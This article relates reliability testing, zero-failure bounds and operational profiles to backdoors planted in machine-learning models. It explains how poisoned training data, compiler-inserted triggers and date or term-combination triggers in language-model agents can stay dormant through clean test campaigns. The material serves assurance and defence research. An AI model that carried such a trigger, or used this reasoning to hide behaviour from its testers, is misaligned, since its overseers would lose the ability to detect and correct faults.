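# Reliability testing on an operational profile and deliberately planted backdoor triggers

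## Operational profiles, failure probabilities and backdoors

Reliability testing estimates how often a system will fail in service. Testers run the system on the kinds of inputs it will receive in ordinary use, in roughly the same proportions, and infer a failure rate from the failures they count. Engineers have used the method on aircraft electronics and on the software that protects nuclear reactors. More recently, researchers have applied it to machine learning, for example to the component an underwater vehicle uses to recognise objects.

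A backdoor is a fault deliberately planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally until its input contains the trigger, a particular feature chosen by the attacker, and then it produces a wrong output. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a research programme on such faults that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. They call a model's backdoor a "trojan" and describe trojans as dormant during normal testing. This raises the question of how much confidence a long, clean test record justifies when the model may contain one. Answering it requires precise terms, most of which software engineers developed for hand-written programs.

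### Inputs, failures and the operational profile

Musa and Ackerman's *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) points out that any nontrivial program accepts far more distinct inputs than anyone could try. An input that works may also differ by only one bit from one that fails, so a tester cannot safely infer from one result how the program will handle a similar input. Their method is to choose test inputs at random and apply statistics to the results. A tester can then claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a program has a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 processor hours without failing.

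A system's *input space* is the set of all inputs it could receive. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes a process-control system whose input space might cover all possible settings of the sensors and controls. For a camera system, the input space is every image the camera could deliver.

A *failure* is an event in which the system receives an input and produces output that departs from the requirements. A *fault* is a defect in the program that can cause failures, and it exists even if nothing ever triggers it. Littlewood and colleagues suggest thinking of a fault as the set of inputs that cause the failure. The union of these sets is the *failure region*, F, which contains every input on which the system fails.

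Some inputs turn up constantly and others hardly ever. The *operational profile*, P, records this. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a quantitative characterisation of how a system will be used. A cash machine, say, might handle withdrawals in 80 per cent of its sessions, balance enquiries in 15 per cent and changes of PIN in 5 per cent. In mathematical terms P is a probability distribution over the input space. It therefore gives a probability to any set of inputs, and the probability it gives to the failure region is the *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd:

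pfd = P(F) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x in F

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) suits equipment such as a reactor protection system, which acts only when the reactor enters a dangerous state, because the number of emergencies should not affect how we judge the equipment. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was required to have a pfd of one in a thousand (Littlewood, 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*).

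The definition carries over to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat P as a density over a continuous input space and replace the sum with an integral over the misclassified inputs. They call the result the probability of misclassification per random input and present it as a natural extension of the pfd. They also point out that some misclassifications are more serious than others. Labelling a red traffic light green endangers people, while labelling a green light red only causes a delay. Someone therefore has to decide which outputs count as failures before estimating the probability.

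*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains why probabilities apply even to a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Nobody can predict which inputs will come next, and nobody knows which of the untried ones lie in F. (Anyone who did know would repair the program.) The same reasoning applies to a trained classifier with fixed parameters.

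The formula also shows why a real fault can add almost nothing to the pfd. F may contain billions of inputs, but they add only as much to the pfd as the probability P assigns them. Littlewood reproduces figures that Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were triggered so rarely that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A tester who samples from P will almost certainly miss such a fault, but this will barely affect the estimated failure rate. Musa and Ackerman stated that reliability measurement is for judging whether a program is good enough for its use, and that finding the inputs on which it fails is outside its domain.

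### Why a program has no failure rate of its own

F depends on the program and on what people require of it, while P depends on where and how they use it. If P changes, the pfd can change even though the program hasn't.

A traffic-sign classifier is a model in a car that receives a camera frame and outputs the name of the sign in it. If one fails on half of the frames in which low sun shines straight into the lens, and on no others, its pfd depends on how common those frames are. In a city where they make up 1 in 10,000 frames, its pfd is 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 frames. On a coast road that people mostly drive at sunset, where they make up 1 in 100, its pfd is 0.005, or one failure in 200.

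Engineers have long known that the reliability of conventional software depends on its environment. Littlewood writes that people speak loosely of a product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. He gives the example of operating systems, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. ANSI, the American standards body, ends its definition of software reliability with the words "in a specified environment". In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2020) agreed with another contributor that most analyses ignore that phrase.

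*Software Reliability as a Function of User Execution Patterns* describes programs that work very well for years, then become quite unreliable when their users give them a different task. Bishop (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, wrote that switching to a radically different profile can massively increase the failure rate, if his model's assumptions hold.

Littlewood thought in 2000 that the available techniques did not allow a tester to convert a failure rate measured under one profile into the rate under another. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) offered a partial solution. Its method recalculates a worst-case bound from the change in how often each segment of the program's code runs, and in some cases it yields a maximum failure rate that holds for any profile. This weakens Littlewood's conclusion for conventional programs. The method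 promises little for a typical image classifier, because such a model runs much the same arithmetic on every frame, so counts of executed code would be nearly identical for a frame it labels correctly and a frame it gets wrong.

### Backdoors in learned components

The classifier in the car is a *learned component*, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Engineers collected a large set of labelled pictures, the *training data*, and ran an algorithm that adjusted the model's numerical parameters until its outputs largely matched the labels. The finished model contains no rules for recognising a stop sign that a reviewer could read and check.

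*Poisoning* means adding doctored examples to the training data. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs with a small blue square sticker on them, and labels each one "speed limit 80". The training algorithm fits the model's parameters to these pictures along with the unaltered ones. If the attack succeeds, the model labels ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a blue square as a speed limit. This example is invented, but the mechanism is general. Reese and colleagues give the example of an intrusion detector, a program that monitors a network for attacks. An attacker who poisoned its training data could later hide a trigger in their own traffic and reliably get past the detector.

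The attacker can be someone outside the carmaker, because developers routinely use public datasets and models pretrained by third parties. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all of this material. A model's supplier can also plant the fault by altering the parameters directly, without poisoning any training data.

A *backdoor* is a fault that someone deliberately plants in a learned component and that produces wrong behaviour only when a trigger is present. The *trigger* is the feature that activates it, here the blue square on a stop sign, and the *trigger set*, T, contains every input with that feature. A *clean model* has no planted backdoor. The *activation rate*, a, is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor acts; the machine-learning literature calls it the attack success rate. It can be below 100 per cent because rain, distance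 or a branch across the sign may prevent the backdoor from acting. Like the pfd, it therefore depends on the conditions, and an attacker who measures it on sharp daylight photographs may get a higher figure than the rate on a wet road at night.

Planting a backdoor and activating it are separate acts. Months can lie between them, and different people can carry them out. Littlewood and colleagues, who were comparing security breaches with ordinary failures, noted that the word "intentional" may refer to either act, which gives four combinations:

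| | Activated by chance | Activated on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault made by mistake** | Low sun falls on the lens and the classifier mislabels the sign | Somebody discovers the weakness and shines a lamp into the lens |
| **Fault planted on purpose** | A child happens to put a blue square on a stop sign | The attacker puts a blue square on a stop sign |

Reliability theory deals mainly with faults that people introduce by mistake and chance activates. Littlewood and colleagues thought its techniques could also cover planted faults, so long as chance alone activates them. This seems right, because if children put stickers on signs at some steady rate, that rate is part of P like anything else on the road. Littlewood and colleagues thought deliberate activation of a malicious fault was perhaps the hardest case to model. Almost all the effort goes into planting the fault, before the system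 enters service. Activating it afterwards is likely to be trivial, and for the stop sign it takes a sticker and a few seconds at the roadside.

### The stickered stop sign in symbols

Before the carmaker puts the classifier on the road, its engineers draw a million camera frames at random from the logs of many cars, have people label the signs, and count the frames on which the classifier's label differs. They draw at random because the definition that Dong and colleagues use assumes that successive inputs are independent, and a sign stays in view for dozens of almost identical frames. None of the million frames shows a stop sign with a blue square.

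| Symbol | Meaning | For the traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| P | operational profile | the distribution of frames that cameras record in ordinary driving |
| T | trigger set | all frames that show a stop sign with a blue square |
| τ | trigger probability, P(T) | the chance that a frame from ordinary driving shows such a sign |
| a | activation rate | the share of frames in T that the classifier labels as a speed limit, say 95 in 100 |
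| f | ordinary failure rate | the chance of a wrong label on a frame without the trigger, say 1 in 1,000 |
| q | attack share | the share of frames in service that an attacker has chosen, by preparing the sign in view |
| Q | input distribution under attack | the distribution of frames once the attacker has put up stickers |

In ordinary driving a frame lies outside T with probability 1 − τ and then fails at the rate f. It lies inside T with probability τ and then fails at the rate a, if one ignores failures on triggered frames that have some other cause. Together these give the pfd under the operational profile:

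pfd = (1 − τ) × f + τ × a

The attacker's trip to the roadside doesn't change the classifier's parameters, the failure region or T. It changes how often the cameras deliver frames from T, because the cars now drive under Q, while the carmaker drew its million test frames from P. The engineers have used their count of wrong labels to estimate how often the classifier fails in ordinary driving. What can they conclude about stickered signs from frames without stickers?

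## What a test campaign without failures shows

The engineers can draw a firm conclusion about ordinary driving. If the classifier mislabels 1 frame in 1,000, they will count about 1,000 wrong labels in their million frames, which, allowing for sampling error, puts the true rate between roughly 0.94 and 1.06 in 1,000. Safety equipment often has to be far more reliable than that, and its testers may see no failures. That result makes a high probability of failure on demand (pfd) implausible, but the pfd may still be above zero because the next input might fail. A short calculation gives the upper limit.

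### The zero-failure bound

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from the operational profile P and the system handles every one correctly. Each input succeeds with probability 1 − pfd, so the chance of a clean campaign is

(1 − pfd)^n

Butler and Finelli (1991) used the same model in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They worked at NASA on control software that may run 10 to 100 times a second. In their model, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure per input.

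A clean campaign becomes less likely as the pfd rises. The 95 per cent upper bound is the pfd at which its chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − pfd)^n = 0.05

pfd = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − pfd is close to −pfd when the pfd is small, and the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. To claim a pfd below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 29,956 failure-free tests, or about 30,000.

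| Claimed pfd | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level takes only about 50% more tests, but claiming a pfd ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 29,956 tests without a failure, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the target. A system with a pfd of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once during the campaign.

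Testers who see one failure can still support the claim if they planned to allow for it, but they then need about 47,400 tests. They cannot plan for 30,000 tests and extend the campaign to 47,400 after seeing a failure, because a system that just misses the target would then have two chances to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

### The chance of surviving a further period

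Someone deciding whether to switch the equipment on may want to know more directly how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived this probability with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and revises them as evidence comes in.

They considered a program that runs continuously and fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The observer starts with no idea what λ is, which they represented by giving every value the same weight. After t0 hours without a failure, the observer's beliefs about λ follow the density t0 × e^(−λt0), which puts little weight on high rates. Averaging the survival chance over that density gives

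chance of surviving a further t hours = t0 / (t0 + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 91 per cent chance of running another 100 hours without failure, a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of running another 10,000. A failure-free record supports a prediction only over a period much shorter than the record.

The two approaches agree closely here. With the same starting beliefs, the probability that λ exceeds 3/t0 is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, which matches the classical bound with hours in place of tests. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the results will generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

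Observers usually know something about a program before the test, such as who wrote it and how the same team's earlier products performed, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that total ignorance is rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that the program had a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their solutions the observer already had to put this chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, and in another at 49.9 per cent, so the test added almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

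### Requirements near one failure in a billion hours

For civil transport aircraft, the usual requirement is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cited a calculation that, even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

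By their formula, an observer with no prior beliefs must see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have an even chance of another billion. They concluded that even if engineers built a system this dependable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. They did not expect better statistical methods to help, because the problem is a shortage of evidence.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by calculating how long testers would have to wait for failures. A system with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission runs for an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. A single copy on test would take over a million years to produce its first failure. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. One failure is also a poor basis for a decision. Testers who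 want at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good system and a 1 per cent chance of accepting one ten times worse have to wait for three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

Engineers often build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts, and might hope to do the same with software. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one execution in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability is about 10^-8 per hour, although the testers only had to measure rates of one in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that the whole gain comes from independence, which nobody can verify at these levels without the impossibly long test that the vote was supposed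 to replace. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained why this can happen even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the next version may fail too.

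A good record with earlier products is weak evidence that a new one will meet a very strict reliability target. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system succeeds at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that the new system misses its target is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

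Regulators responded in different ways. The guidance for civil avionics set no numerical requirements for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not give enough confidence in the numbers. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred safety assessments from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so the plant also needed separate protection. The nuclear rule makes better use of testing, because 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim at that limit.

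### Miles without a fatal crash

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, with miles in place of tests and fatal crashes as the failures. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 2.996 divided by that rate is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

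Matching human drivers is the least demanding target researchers have considered. Dong and colleagues refer to studies of cars that would be a hundred times safer than human drivers, for which the same calculation requires 27.5 billion miles without a death.

An operator can get an answer sooner by counting less serious crashes, which happen more often. In an invented example, human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on certain roads, and a robotaxi fleet has 20 in 100 million miles on the same roads. At the human rate, the fleet would have had about 100. The 95 per cent upper bound on a count of 20 is about 29, so the operator can claim with some confidence that its injury crash rate is less than a third of the human rate.

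A fleet with the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would still have a 34 per cent chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone. To infer fewer deaths from fewer injuries, the operator has to assume that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. This is plausible if the crashes differ only in speed. It is less convincing for a fault that is rarely triggered but causes a severe crash when it is, because such a fault would hardly affect the injury count.

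The comparison also depends on how crashes were recorded and where the miles were driven. Human drivers may leave minor crashes unreported, while a company's cars record every contact, which makes the company look worse. If its cars avoid snow and motorways while the human figures include them, the company may look better. Even a well-matched comparison shows only how the fleet performed on those roads with the software it was running at the time.

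### Counting failures cell by cell in a classifier

Classifiers raise a further difficulty. A model may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Dong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, argued that a reliability estimate for such a model should include evidence of how it behaves around each test input as well as on it. Their method divides the input space into small cells and adds up the results:

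pfd = the sum over all cells of (probability that P gives to the cell) × (share of inputs in the cell that the model mislabels)

The cells have to be small enough for all inputs in one cell to have the same correct label. Researchers have observed that in real image collections, pictures of different things are always some minimum distance apart, compared pixel by pixel. Dong and colleagues estimate this distance from the data and choose a cell size below it. They estimate how often inputs from each cell occur by placing a smooth bump over every recorded input and summing the bumps. To find the share of inputs in a cell that are mislabelled, they run the model on random inputs from that cell.

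The method was demonstrated on an exercise set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes. With the square divided into 62,500 cells, the estimated probability of failure on demand was 0.00489, with a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.00490. Weighting every cell equally would have given a failure rate of only 0.00298. The estimate is higher because the model made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points also fell.

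The model mislabelled 1.8 per cent of the ordinary test points, almost four times the estimated pfd, even though a bound so close to the estimate suggests great precision. Dong and colleagues attribute the low failure rate within cells to the model's robustness. Part of the gap may come from the way they handle cells that contain no recorded data. These cells have no labels, so they treat the model's most common prediction in each cell as correct. If the model gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, as a backdoor can make it do, the cell contributes no failures. They acknowledge that treating the most common prediction as correct is a strong assumption if the model does worse than guessing in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

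Images need a further compromise, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle looked for six kinds of object in a tank, using images of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or almost 200,000 numbers each. Dong and colleagues trained a second model to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the profile in that smaller space, and tested a random sample of cells around the original images. Their reliability estimate is therefore based only on cells near images they already had.

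They also tried the method on a wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, including a stop sign. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers add slightly altered images that fool the model to its training data. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated pfd for the underwater vehicle and for two standard image collections. On the robot, however, it cut the model's average precision on test images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested it could make the robot less reliable overall. A test of robustness alone would have missed this, because small changes to an image affected the model's output less, even though it recognised fewer signs correctly.

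### Tasks in a row for a language model

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) extends the approach to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks, drawn from a stated operational profile, without failing. If each task succeeds with probability θ, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is θ^n, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound with θ in place of 1 − pfd.

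The method groups tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning, and divides these into subdomains. Results in one subdomain influence the estimates for others in the same domain, since a model that writes good Python for beginners' exercises will probably do reasonably well at data analysis in Python. The method weights each group by its share of expected use. It accepts a range of prior beliefs instead of a single set, for example that a model's success rate in reasoning is between 80 and 90 per cent and that this belief should count as much as 30 to 100 observations. The result is a range of estimates that narrows as test results accumulate.

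The experiments covered two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, all since superseded, on four public benchmarks. Expected reliability was between about 0.80 and 0.87 for the next single task and fell quickly over longer runs. If those figures are treated as fixed success rates, the chance of completing ten tasks without a failure is only 11 to 25 per cent.

The choice of profile could affect reliability more than the choice of model. In the reported results, GPT-4o answered 91 per cent of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55 per cent on RACE-H, a reading test for high-school pupils. Its success rate is therefore 87 per cent if nine questions in ten resemble BoolQ, but 59 per cent if nine in ten resemble RACE-H. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89 to 85 per cent. The paper's table and its discussion of the plots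 rank the models differently on RACE-H, so these numbers are better evidence of how a profile affects reliability than of how good GPT-4o was.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real operational profile, so they used benchmark sizes as a stand-in and warned against doing this for an actual deployment. Their method has no equivalent of the robustness tests within cells. They also separate reliability from security, which has to consider someone trying to make the system fail.

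### What the calculations assume

All these results depend on representative test inputs. Critics object that developers often collect equal amounts of training and test data for each category, so that a model learns rare cases as well as common ones, and that such data does not resemble ordinary use. Dong and colleagues reply that testers can reweight the data to match historical records or expert judgement, or add simulated inputs. Littlewood and Strigini point to industrial projects in which predictions from tests agreed with later experience. The case for reweighting is convincing for frequent kinds of input, where testers can check the weights against records, but weaker for inputs so rare that the records contain none. Testers can also oversample unusual inputs and correct for it afterwards, provided they know by how much they oversampled.

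The formula (1 − pfd)^n also requires the tests to be independent. Suppose a carmaker tests 30,000 frames that show 1,000 signs in 30 almost identical frames each. If the classifier gets either all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong, the campaign amounts to only 1,000 tests, and the bound on the pfd rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Drawing frames at random from many cars' logs, as the engineers did, avoids this problem. Independence is easier to achieve for equipment such as a reactor protection system, because emergencies are rare and the system can return to its initial state between them.

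Language models carry information from one task to the next when they keep a conversation in memory. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues start a new session for every task. This keeps the test tasks independent but does not cover agents that work through a long series of connected steps. To see how much memory matters, they put about 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one session and recalculated reliability with assumed success rates of 91.5, 94.0 and 94.5 per cent. The estimates moved smoothly with the rate. This is limited reassurance, because a user with a long-running agent may worry more about one early mistake spoiling everything after it than about a slightly different average.

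Developers usually repair the faults that testing reveals, and they would like to count the earlier successes towards the repaired version. Reliability growth models are an attempt to do this by predicting the next failure from the lengthening gaps between past ones. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first expose the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves reliability less.

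A repair can also introduce a new fault, though most reliability growth models assume that it does not. For a safety-critical system, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without failures. The problem is worse for learned components, because retraining may adjust every parameter in a model and change its response to any input, whereas a programmer who corrects one line can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. The cautious course after retraining is to restart the count of failure-free tests.

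The checker also has to recognise failures when they happen. If the checker notices only half of them, 30,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. In general, if the checker notices a share s of failures, the bound after n apparently clean tests is 3/(s × n). This correction is small if the checker is careful and misses failures only at random. The formula does not hold if the checker makes the same mistakes as the system, because s may then be zero for a whole class of inputs, and no number of tests will reveal those failures.

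The need to check answers also limits how fast anyone can test. Butler and Finelli considered it very optimistic to assume a test could run a thousand times faster than normal operation, since someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. Language models often have no specification to check answers against. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues reply that a reliability figure is always relative to a stated definition of failure, and they compared two definitions on 257 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 47.1 per cent when only its first program counted, and on 49.4 per cent when any of three attempts could pass. The definitions made little difference here, but both relied on automatic tests of whether a program worked, and no such test exists for a legal summary or medical advice.

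Finally, the reliability claim holds only if the operational profile stays the same after testing ends. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure per input, and noted that without this assumption testers would have the harder task of estimating a separate rate for every stage of a mission. Dong and colleagues propose to keep estimating the profile while the system is in use and to revise the reliability claim if the profile shifts suddenly. This is reasonable for changes in weather, roads or customers, but an attacker can change the inputs at any time.

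## How rarely triggers occur and how backdoored models behave without them

A backdoor will probably escape a reliability test if testers seldom encounter its trigger and the model otherwise works about as well as a clean one. For the stop-sign classifier, this means the trigger probability τ has to be tiny and the ordinary failure rate f has to stay close to a clean model's. A campaign of n inputs contains n × τ triggered inputs on average. If τ is 1 in 10 million, a campaign of a million frames contains 0.1 on average, and about nine in ten such campaigns contain none. If τ is 1 in 10,000, a campaign of that size contains about 100, and engineers who look through the failures will find many stop signs with blue squares. Attackers can often meet both conditions, but how easily depends on how they plan to deliver the trigger.

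### How hard a trigger is to guess

The strongest claim that triggers can be extremely rare comes from *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), an attack on compilers, the programs that translate a trained model into processor instructions. The altered compiler adds code to the model that checks every input for a pattern and replaces the model's output when the pattern appears.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. For text, the attacker picks a list of spacings, and the backdoor activates when a word such as "and" recurs at exactly those spacings. In one demonstration, a filter for harmful content flagged a violent threat but passed a similar one in which "and" recurred at the chosen spacings. For images, the pattern covers a 10-by-10-pixel patch. The patch has 300 colour values, three per pixel, and the attacker decides which must equal a reference value and which must differ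 from it. A difference of one step in brightness is enough, so nobody can see the trigger.

Clifford and colleagues measure the rarity of a trigger by its *entropy*, the number of correct yes-or-no guesses a person would need to work it out if they already knew its style. For a text trigger with Q occurrences of the word and spacings between 1 and K,

entropy = log2(K^Q) bits

Their example has K = 9 and Q = 7, which gives 9^7 or about 4.8 million combinations, just over 22 bits. (Seven words have only six gaps, which would give 19 bits, but the argument is the same.) The image trigger has 2^300 combinations, or 300 bits. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for the text pattern and found no match.

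Entropy describes how hard a trigger is to guess. A random guess among the 4.8 million combinations has a 1 in 4.8 million chance of being right. That chance equals τ, the pattern's frequency in ordinary use, if every input contains exactly one of the possible patterns and the operational profile P spreads the inputs evenly over them. Clifford and colleagues explicitly make part of this assumption by treating every spacing from 1 to 9 as equally likely.

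Clifford and colleagues found no matches for the pattern when they searched English Wikipedia, which contains several billion words. If each word had a 1 in 4.8 million chance of starting the pattern, they would have found hundreds. They found none because "and" makes up only about 3 words in 100. If writers placed it at random, the chance of finding it in all seven required places would be about 2 in 100 billion. But writers neither space "and" evenly nor place it at random. Some often join clauses with it, as the King James Bible does, so their prose will come closer to the pattern than an encyclopaedia does. The rule that Clifford and colleagues give also accepts any repeated word in place of "and", so a tester who wants to estimate τ must also count matches on "the" and on commas.

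The formula can also make a trigger seem rarer than it is. It assigns 300 bits of entropy to every mask for the image patch, including the mask that requires all 300 values to equal the reference. A photograph with a patch of overexposed white sky satisfies that mask.

Entropy does limit τ if the attacker chooses the pattern at random. Suppose there are N possible patterns and no input displays more than m of them at once. Adding up τ for all N patterns then gives at most m, so

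average τ ≤ m / N

whatever the operational profile looks like. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 46,000 places for the patch and, at each place, about 17 million possible combinations of reference values, so m is below a trillion. Dividing by 2^300 leaves an average τ below 10^-78. A few masks, such as the all-equal one, are common in photographs, but an attacker who picks at random will practically never draw one of them. Clifford and colleagues are therefore right that the image trigger will not turn up by accident, even though 2^-300 is not its frequency. For the text trigger, with far fewer combinations, the Wikipedia search is better evidence. By the zero-failure bound, it puts the frequency below roughly 1 in a billion words, for prose like Wikipedia's.

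### Triggers made of ordinary things

Other attackers have used triggers that people see every day. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was one of the first demonstrations of a backdoor in a neural network. The researchers marked traffic signs with a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Any passer-by who stuck a similar note on a stop sign could activate this backdoor without knowing that it existed.

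In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary picture, so τ was zero for that collection. If a bank used the same model on images from a scanner where a speck of dust on the glass produced that bright pixel, τ might be close to 1.

Triggers for language models can be ordinary as well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists rare phrases, a date, a political or geographic context, the contents of a web page, the name of a tool the model can call, and the joint appearance of two or three specialist terms. People can easily misjudge τ for the last of these, because terms from the same field tend to appear together. Suppose each of three terms appears in 1 message in 1,000. If they appeared independently,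 all three would appear together in 1 message in a billion. If instead half the messages with the first term also contain the second, and half of those contain the third, all three appear in 1 message in 4,000.

A date is an unusual trigger because its frequency jumps. If a backdoor acts whenever the prompt gives a date after 1 January next year, and every prompt includes the current date, τ is 0 in all the logs testers can collect this year and rises to 1 once that date has passed.

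### Estimating how often triggered inputs occur

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal account of trigger probability, which the final TrojAI report of 2026 repeats and extends. The account begins with a trigger function A that turns an ordinary input x into a triggered copy A(x), for example by pasting a blue square onto a stop sign.

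The *backdoor region*, B, is the set of ordinary inputs x for which the backdoored model gives A(x) the label the attacker wants, while a clean model gives that label to neither x nor A(x). The condition on the clean model excludes changes that would produce the label without a backdoor, such as covering a stop sign with a genuine speed-limit sign.

Tang and colleagues then compare how often the ordinary inputs and their triggered copies occur in normal use:

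κ = P(B) / P(A(B))

P(A(B)) is the probability that an input contains the trigger and the backdoor acts on it. It corresponds to τ × a, the backdoor's contribution to the probability of failure on demand (pfd) in ordinary use. If stop signs appear in 1 frame in 50 and κ is 10,000, that contribution is 1 in 500,000.

They estimated κ for six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures divided equally into ten classes. Each backdoor made the model mistake one class for another, so B could contain at most a tenth of the pictures. Dividing a tenth by κ gives the highest frequency consistent with each estimate.

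| Attack | Trigger | Activation rate | Estimated κ | Implied frequency, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | small change optimised to resemble ordinary pictures | 99.9% | 22 | 1 in 220 |
| WB | change that keeps the model's internal features close to normal | 83.4% | 55 | 1 in 550 |
| BadNets | small fixed mark | 100.0% | 400 | 1 in 4,000 |
| SIG | faint waves | 98.1% | 420 | 1 in 4,200 |
| IAB | a different mark for each picture | 98.1% | 45,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
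| CB | two ordinary pictures blended into one | 86.7% | 61 million | 1 in 600 million |

The blended pictures are by far the rarest, although the pictures they combine are ordinary. Pictures of cars and pictures of birds are both common, but a camera hardly ever produces a blend of the two. A trigger built from everyday features may therefore be very rare if the combination is unusual enough.

The absolute figures are much less trustworthy than their order. Tang and colleagues trained a second model to generate pictures similar to the real ones, used it to estimate how probable each picture was, and combined this with an estimate of the relative size of B and A(B). They did not count triggers in real pictures. If the figure of 1 in 4,000 were right, about a dozen of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 would already carry the BadNets mark, which is hard to believe of a fixed pattern.

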